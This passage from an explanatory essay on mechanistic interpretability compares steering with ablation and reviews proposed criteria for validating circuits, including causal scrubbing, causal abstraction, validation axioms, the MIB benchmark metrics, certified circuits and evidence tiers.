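With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. Retraining alone cannot explain this, because the original classifier was trained on the same biased examples. Removing the gender features forced the final layer to rely on other information. In Gemma, though, SHIFT without retraining did much worse than the concept bottleneck, a baseline that classifies a biography only by how closely it matches a set of chosen concepts.

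Removing random features is a weak control because many of them may hardly respond to biographies. A stronger comparison, which requires the balanced data, removes the features with the largest measured effect on gender predictions. SHIFT did about as well as this comparison in Pythia and somewhat worse in Gemma.

The poor result for neurons is less conclusive, because Marks and colleagues counted coordinates of an MLP block's output as neurons. Arora and colleagues found that this choice makes neurons look worse.

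The experiment tested all three parts of the inference. The classifier stopped relying on gender, became better at identifying professions, and worked on male nurses and female professors, neither of which appeared in its training data. The researchers did not test whether the underlying language model lost other abilities. Such a loss matters little for a dedicated classifier but would matter for a chatbot.

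They also did not ablate the whole circuit. The circuit explained a biased classifier, so it included the bias, and its causal scores could not show which features were unwanted. A person had to decide that, and could do so only because the features were interpretable. For this use, having interpretable features mattered at least as much as passing tests of necessity and sufficiency.

### Steering compared with ablation

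Steering is a common way of controlling a model without changing its weights. Researchers choose a direction in activation space, such as the average difference between activations on true and false answers, and add it while the model runs. If $h$ is an activation vector and $v$ is a direction of length 1, then

$$\text{steering: } h' = h + \alpha v \qquad\qquad \text{ablating the direction: } h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

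where $\alpha$ is the strength of the steering. Ablating a whole component goes further and replaces all of $h$. Ablation removes what a part contributed on a given prompt, while steering adds a signal that the part may never produce by itself. Later components read only the sum in the residual stream, so they can respond to the signal whichever component wrote it. A head that is unnecessary for a behaviour can therefore be a good place to steer it.

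Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that successful steering can be misleading. They used Alpaca 7B and TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. An earlier method picked the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true from false answers, and steered each along a fixed direction. With this method, steering the chosen heads worked far better than steering random ones, which seemed to confirm that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

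Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit for a given set of heads. With these edits, 16 random heads were often as good as the chosen 16, and both came close to fine-tuning across all the heads. Of 24 heads picked at random and each edited on its own, five worked about as well as fine-tuning. The advantage of the chosen heads had mostly come from the simple way of steering them.

The single-head edit was only partly local, because it wrote through one head but its strength on each prompt could depend on the activations of every head in the layer. Training also searched for any edit that produced truthful answers, and Liu and Chen found that such searches can exploit routes a model does not normally use. The experiment still shows that successful steering at a location is weak evidence that the model normally computes the behaviour there.

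Some findings about circuits carry over to steering better than others. Necessity does not carry over, for the reason above. Overlap between circuits is also a poor guide, because two tasks can share a component and read different directions from it. Superposition can still cause side effects. In the earlier example of three features represented by two neurons, $u_1 \cdot u_2 = -\tfrac{1}{2}$, so adding $2u_1$ changes the reading of feature 2 by

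$$2u_1 \cdot u_2 = -1$$

The steering lowers feature 2's reading by 1. If feature 2 is inactive, its reading falls from 0 to −1, which has no effect in a network that sets negative values to 0. If it is active with a strength of 1, its reading falls to 0, which erases the feature. A test would miss this damage unless it included prompts that use feature 2.

Steering also risks producing unnatural activations. Grant and colleagues found that adding an average difference moves activations outside their normal range, and a larger $\alpha$ moves them further. Self-repair is only partly a concern for steering. Counterweights may oppose an added signal as they oppose a natural one, but backups take over when a component is removed, and steering does not remove it.

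### Usable levers and correct explanations

The toy network shows why a circuit that explains a behaviour poorly can still be a useful place to intervene. Neither {C} nor {A, B} can perform task 1 by itself, but someone who wants to disable task 1 can ablate {C} if they don't need task 2, or {A, B} if they do. An intervention only has to change the behaviour in the conditions where someone will use it, so its target doesn't have to describe how the model normally produces that behaviour, as an explanation must.

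A correct circuit can also be a poor place to intervene. {A, B, C} is complete for task 1, but ablating it also disables task 2. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that interventions on real models can fail in another way, because an edit to a part that produces the answer can leave the model able to retrieve the underlying knowledge when the question is worded differently.

Someone who only wants to change a model's behaviour may not need to find a circuit. If they have examples of the behaviour they want, they can fine-tune the whole model, and a localised intervention has to work better than fine-tuning to justify searching for the circuit. Circuits have a clearer advantage when such examples are missing. In Marks and colleagues' experiment, the training labels fitted gender and profession equally well, so the classifier could not have learned from further training on them which one it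 was supposed to use.

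## Further criteria proposed for circuits

A circuit can be necessary and sufficient and still vary from prompt to prompt, contribute to unrelated tasks, or depend on using one kind of ablation. A different circuit may also meet both criteria equally well. Researchers have proposed further tests to detect these problems. Some examine what each part of a circuit computes, while others assess the circuit's stability or the strength of the evidence for it.

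### Testing a stated interpretation

Ablating a circuit tests where a computation happens but not what its steps are. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test both. Researchers write their interpretation as a small algorithm and match each step to a part of the model. They then replace activations in every way that should make no difference if the interpretation is right, and measure how much of the model's performance remains.

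Suppose a model reads three numbers and answers "yes" if the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that unit 1 checks the first number, unit 2 checks the second, and unit 3 is irrelevant. When the model reads (5, 6, 7), researchers can give unit 1 its activation from (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both inputs. They can give unit 3 its activation from any input. The method works back from the output and makes all such swaps at once. If units 1 and 2 had each other's roles, the swaps would often change the answer, whereas ablating both units would give the same result whichever unit checked which number.

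The Redwood team tried this on a transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. They hypothesised which three heads determine the answer and what each one checks. When they added an explanation of how some of these heads do their checks, the model kept 84% or 88% of its performance, depending on the heads. When they explained all three, it kept only 72%.

They also tested the usual account of induction heads, that these heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. In a two-layer model, this account preserved only 35% of performance. This rose to 86% after the researchers let the heads compare three consecutive tokens and receive information by more routes.

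Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. If the recipient's name came first in every IOI prompt, "copy the name that occurs once" and "copy the first name" would allow the same swaps. A hypothesis can also score too well because it omits something. Redwood Research gives the example of the negative name mover heads, which lower performance on IOI. An explanation that ignores them may seem to account for more than it does. It is also unclear what score is good enough, and a co-author later commented that they were confused about how to interpret the scores.

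Causal abstraction also compares a model with an algorithm, but it includes swaps that should change the answer. Suppose the input to the model above is (1, 2, 9), for which the answer is "no". Researchers replace unit 1's activation with the one it has on (5, 0, 0), and make the matching change in the algorithm by setting "the first number is greater than 3" to true. The algorithm now outputs "yes", so the model should too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the two outputs agree.

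Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) show in *Causal Abstraction* that ordinary circuit tests are a special case of causal abstraction with a very simple algorithm, which has an input, an output and a switch that records whether researchers have ablated something. This algorithm has no variable for the concept that the ablated part represents, so the test can show that a model uses a concept but not how. They classify causal scrubbing the same way because it never intervenes on the algorithm itself.

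High accuracy depends on how researchers match activations to the algorithm's steps. A flexible enough mapping can fit almost any algorithm, and a trained search can find a direction that works only through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

### Checking the intermediate steps

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) object that causal scrubbing and interchange interventions judge an interpretation mainly by the final output. They propose four axioms that also compare intermediate results. Let $t$ be the model and $h$ the interpretation, each split into the same number of steps. The function $\alpha_i$ maps the model's activations after step $i$ to the interpretation's symbols, and $\gamma_i$ maps symbols back to activations.

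| Axiom | What has to match on nearly all inputs |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | $\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x))$ and $h_{\le i}(x)$ |
| Component equivalence | $\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x))$ and $h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\le i-1}(x)))$ |
| Prefix replaceability | $t(x)$ and $t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_{\le i}(x)))$ |
| Component replaceability | $t(x)$ and $t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\le i-1}(x)))))$ |

Here $t_{\le i}$ means the first $i$ steps of the model and $t_{>i}$ means the rest. The equivalence axioms compare intermediate results. The replaceability axioms insert the interpretation's result into the model and check whether the final answer stays the same. The component versions test one step at a time, starting from what the model computed, while the prefix versions run the interpretation from the beginning. Both are useful because small errors can add up. If each of 20 steps is wrong on a different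 5% of inputs, the whole interpretation could be wrong on every input.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that solves a logic puzzle called 2-SAT. The model reads ten clauses, such as "$x_0$ or not $x_1$", and determines whether some assignment of true and false to up to five variables satisfies them all. It was right 99.76% of the time. They concluded that the first layer identifies the clauses and that 34 neurons in the second layer then check the 32 possible assignments. The model answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

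The neurons have two kinds of description, simple rules and decision trees. Under a simple rule, a neuron is active if any assignment on a list holds. A decision tree can also include assignments that make the neuron less active. The table gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for how often each description was wrong.

| Test of the 34 neurons | Simple rules | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
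| Predicted activity differs from the model's | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Final answer changes when the prediction replaces the activity | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| The same, without amplifying the activity | 13.5% | 24.9% |

The simple rules reproduced the model's answers better but described its neurons less accurately. A researcher who tested only the output would have preferred the worse account of the mechanism.

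The last row shows a weakness in the replaceability tests. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active if its value exceeded 0.5, but gave it a value of 2 when they inserted their predictions. Without this amplification, the errors were much larger. The axioms do not restrict the choice of $\gamma$, so part of a good score can come from the translation.

The choice of $\alpha$ also matters. Palumbo and colleagues tested a published explanation of a small transformer that does modular addition. The explanation matched perfectly when they treated intermediate values as equal if they had the same effect on later steps. When they rounded the values to one decimal place instead, the second step never matched.

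The axioms require a complete interpretation of every step, and nobody has one for a large language model. They also do not test whether the parts serve other tasks.

### Faithfulness at many sizes

A single faithfulness score depends on how large a circuit the researcher decided to keep. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, remove this choice by testing circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of a model's edges to all of them. At each size, faithfulness is

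$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

where $m$ is a logit difference and "empty" means that every component has been ablated. They then plot $f$ against the share of edges $k$ and summarise the curve in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that do the task well, while the circuit-model distance (CMD) penalises any difference from the model, including better performance. Suppose one method's circuits score 1 at every size, while another's score 0.6 over half the range of sizes and 1.4 over the other half. Both methods have a CPR of 1, but their CMDs are 0 and 0.4. A circuit for IOI that leaves out the negative name movers could therefore score better on CPR but worse on CMD.

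The benchmark fixes the corrupted inputs and keeps a private test set, which for IOI contains new names and objects. It also includes a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, so researchers can check whether a method finds the right edges. These features make it harder to pick a favourable circuit size or prompt.

However, the two areas are not very informative about small circuits. As defined, they give circuits with less than 10% of the edges only a tenth of the total weight, although most researchers look for circuits much smaller than that. The scores are also used to compare discovery methods, so a good score does not validate any particular circuit. They do not measure consistency across examples or damage to other tasks.

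### Circuits that survive changes to the dataset

Circuits often change when researchers draw a new sample of prompts. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, reduce this problem by repeating the search and keeping only the parts that it selects reliably:

1. Make 1,000 random versions of the dataset, deleting each example with probability $p$.
2. Run the same search on each version.
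3. Keep a unit if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the resulting circuits, with a margin for sampling error, and leave out the rest.

This resembles the consensus threshold that Li and Subramani used, except that each vote comes from a sample of prompts instead of a single one. The theorem in the paper promises that the decision to keep a unit will not change if someone adds, removes or replaces up to $r$ examples, where

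$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the ratio is 1.17, so $r = 1$. Protecting against five changes at the same threshold would require deleting about 89% of the examples each time.

The formula guarantees slightly less than this. Suppose the search selects a unit whenever at least one of six particular examples is present. At $p = 0.6$, this happens in $1 - 0.6^6 = 95.3\%$ of the versions, so the unit passes. Removing one of the six lowers the share to $1 - 0.6^5 = 92.2\%$, and the unit no longer passes. The formula does guarantee that the search still selects the unit in more than half of the versions.

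In GPT-2 small, the method made circuits from EAP-IG smaller without losing accuracy. Circuits reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the edges instead of 30% on IOI, and with 1% instead of 4% on Greater-Than. On IOI prompts from a different distribution, the certified circuit reached 100% accuracy with 48.7% of the edges, while the ordinary one reached 99% with 80%. These results use the best settings for each language task, so the reductions in size may be smaller for someone who has to choose the settings in advance.

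The results for image classifiers are harder to interpret. On a set of difficult photographs, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits were right 94% of the time. The researchers found a separate circuit for each class and tested it only on images of that class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. A circuit that does so much better than the model does not faithfully describe how the model classifies those images.

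A stable circuit can also be wrong, because certification removes variation caused by the sample but not a bias in the search. If a search always picks the same MLP blocks whatever the text, those blocks will easily pass the vote. If it always finds {A, C} in the toy network and never {B, C}, {A, C} will pass too.

### Grading the evidence

Mechanistic Validity, a framework for evaluating claims about circuits, sorts the evidence into five kinds of validity instead of combining it into one score. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* then assigns each claim to one of five tiers. To reach a tier, a claim has to meet every condition of that tier and of every tier below it.

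| Tier | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise claim that could be false, and at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Necessity, with a larger effect than ablating a random set of the same size |
| Mechanistically supported | Sufficiency, specificity, consistency and a reliable, calibrated measurement |
| Triangulated | Agreement between methods with different assumptions, and robustness to new prompts or model sizes |
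| Validated | A known function for every part, a confirmed new prediction and a tested limit on where the claim applies |

Two other verdicts are not part of this order. A claim is "underdetermined" if the evidence fits rival explanations equally well, and "disconfirmed" if the evidence contradicts it.

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* judges the IOI circuit to be "causally suggestive, approaching mechanistically supported". The evidence for the circuit's necessity and sufficiency is good, and the account of its steps is coherent. But nobody has systematically tested whether ablating the circuit harms performance on other tasks, its score depends on the kind of ablation, and other circuits for IOI do about as well. The case study includes a table for testing double dissociation across three circuits and four tasks, but only one of the 12 cells has a value.

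The case study also gets that value wrong. It reports that ablating the circuit lowers the logit difference by 87%, but Wang and colleagues' 87% is the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovers when it runs alone. Correcting this mistake would not change the circuit's tier, because the missing tests are enough to keep it there.

The framework's pages are also inconsistent with one another. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 3* uses the three name mover heads to illustrate the third tier and scores their specificity against subject-verb agreement, but according to the case study, that test was never reported. *Verdict Anatomy* requires only partial evidence of specificity and consistency for the same tier. The framework also describes induction heads as the best candidate for "triangulated", although the simple account of them preserved only 35% of performance when tested with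 causal scrubbing.

New experiments can address some of the case study's gaps, such as consistency across training runs, which it lists as untested. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random seed. All six were at least 98.9% accurate on IOI. The study looked for the smallest set of attention heads that could switch a model's answer when their activations were replaced with those from another prompt. GPT-2 small needed three heads. Each of the other models needed two, and a search of every pair among the 144 heads found exactly one that worked. Such a search can rule out other sets of the same size, but only when the sets are very small.

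According to the case study, the 87% score also has no confidence interval. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats such a score as an estimate of an average over all possible inputs and interventions. It provides intervals that stay valid when researchers choose further tests as they go. A narrow interval would make the score more reliable, but it would not show that the circuit is the right explanation.

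Barez and colleagues propose a similar framework with a formula for each criterion. Their specificity score divides the effect of ablating a circuit on its own task by the sum of its effects on that task and a set of others. A circuit that damages every task equally would score 1/2 with two tasks in total and 1/6 with six, so the score means little without the number of tasks. They also propose judging an explanation by whether people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs better after seeing it, a criterion that most other proposals lack.

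Comparing tasks may not reveal what a circuit responds to within its own task. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) therefore subtracts the effect of a control intervention that is as similar as possible to the real one but lacks the variable under test. For IOI, this could show whether an intervention works because it carries the right name or only because it disturbs the name movers.

### Disclosing assumptions

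Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often confuse validation with identification. A validation score, such as faithfulness, records what happened when researchers intervened. Identification is the argument that the result supports a particular causal explanation, given certain assumptions. In the toy network, for example, {A, C} is perfectly faithful, but concluding that it is the whole mechanism would also require the false assumption that nothing else can perform A's function.

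Lin and Liu audited ten papers chosen to cover different methods. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five used a validation score as causal support without distinguishing the two, and three did so in part. The other two papers, both studies of how validation can fail, distinguished validation from causal support.

Some of the coding is debatable. In their study of IOI, Wang and colleagues searched for subsets of heads that would show their circuit to be incomplete and reported finding some, but Lin and Liu record no attempt at falsification. Lin and Liu also say the study patched 10 attention heads, although the circuit has 26.

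In a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. They judged that 19 to 26 of the papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The table shows the coders' agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| What they coded | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Whether the abstract makes a causal claim | 0.56 |
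| Whether the paper discloses its assumptions | 0.26 |
| Whether it tests them | 0.52 |
| Whether it substitutes validation for identification | 0.43 |

Lin and Liu attribute the low agreement on disclosure to papers stating their assumptions unclearly, but unclear coding rules could equally explain it. When another person recoded the same 30 papers, agreement with the earlier result on disclosure was only 0.08. The coders saw only the title, abstract and publication details, which would rarely show a section on assumptions, so finding none in 30 papers is weak evidence. The audit of ten papers is better evidence because it used the main text, but it is small and had a single coder.

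Their proposed rule does not depend on these counts. A paper that uses causal language should:

1. state in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim;
2. name the strategy that supports the claim;
3. list its assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
4. test each core assumption, show how the results change if it fails, or state what finding would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

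Lin and Liu accept that such sections could become a formality, and want reviewers to look for real tests. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a language-model tool that checks whether a written explanation of a circuit gives evidence for each item on a checklist. Such a tool can detect missing tests, but not whether the reported tests were good. Researchers also cannot disclose an assumption they have not thought of. For example, a researcher who did not know about Liu and Chen's planted pathways could not disclose the assumption that there were none.

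### Matching the criteria to the claim

The tests a circuit needs depend on what researchers claim about it. In the table, an asterisk marks an inference from the experiments and examples above that goes beyond the published frameworks.

| Claim | Necessity | Sufficiency | Consistency | Specificity | Robustness to ablation | Transfer to new inputs | Measured side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
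| "These parts matter here" | Yes | No | No | No | Name the ablation | No* | No* |
| "This is how the model does the task" | Yes | Yes | In function, not units* | No* | Yes | Yes | No* |
| "Changing this will change only that behaviour" | Only for ablation* | No* | No* | Yes | Test the planned change* | Yes* | Yes |

The claim "these parts matter here" roughly matches the "causally suggestive" tier, which requires necessity, a random control and a named ablation method, but not sufficiency, consistency or specificity. "Here" limits the claim to the prompts tested, so the claim needs no evidence about new inputs or side effects. A failed test of necessity does not refute it, because a backup component may have compensated for the ablated parts.

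The claim that a circuit is how the model does the task requires both necessity and sufficiency, because an explanation should not leave out a backup or an essential step. Mechanistic Validity also requires consistency, and counts it against a circuit if its sufficiency depends on which ablation is used. A disagreement between ablations matters less if the ablations only define the task differently. The circuit must also transfer to prompts other than those used to find it, because the claim covers the whole task.

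The framework would also require specificity for this claim, but a correct explanation can include parts that other tasks share, such as Merullo and colleagues' mover heads. The model can also use different units on different prompts, so low Reuse@P does not refute the explanation if circuits from different prompts work on each other's examples.

A circuit could pass every test in this row without the results showing what its parts compute. In the 2-SAT model, two descriptions of the same neurons each reproduced nearly all the answers. A claim about how a model does a task therefore also needs a test of the stated steps, such as interchange interventions or the equivalence axioms.

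The claim "Changing this will change only that behaviour" is about an intervention, so the most relevant test is to perform that intervention. Researchers who plan to ablate the circuit need to show that ablating it stops the behaviour. They don't need to show this if they plan to steer it, because steering can work through a part that is normally unnecessary. The circuit doesn't have to be sufficient either, as {A, B} in the toy network illustrates. Nor does it matter whether the same units recur in every circuit or what other kinds of ablation do, as long as the planned change works on every kind of prompt where people will use it.

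Specificity and side effects have separate columns because they are measured differently. A specificity gap compares how much ablation damages a few chosen tasks. To measure side effects, researchers make the planned change and check a much wider range of behaviour, including responses to prompts designed to reveal damage, like those that exposed the side effects of editing facts.

One objection is that perhaps no known circuit meets all the criteria. The IOI circuit does not, and none of the circuits from trained models passed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests. The only examples that Mechanistic Validity places in its highest tier come from toy models. For some tasks, meeting every criterion may be impossible, as it is for task 1 in the toy network.

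None of the three claims needs every criterion, which makes this objection less serious, but it is harder to answer for the claim "this is how the model does the task". Buck Shlegeris, who co-authored causal scrubbing, doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model and expects that nobody will. Shlegeris would instead judge work on model internals by its performance on practical tasks. Practical performance is a reasonable way to assess an intervention, but it cannot replace tests of an explanation, because steering random attention heads can work as well as steering the heads that supposedly produce the behaviour.
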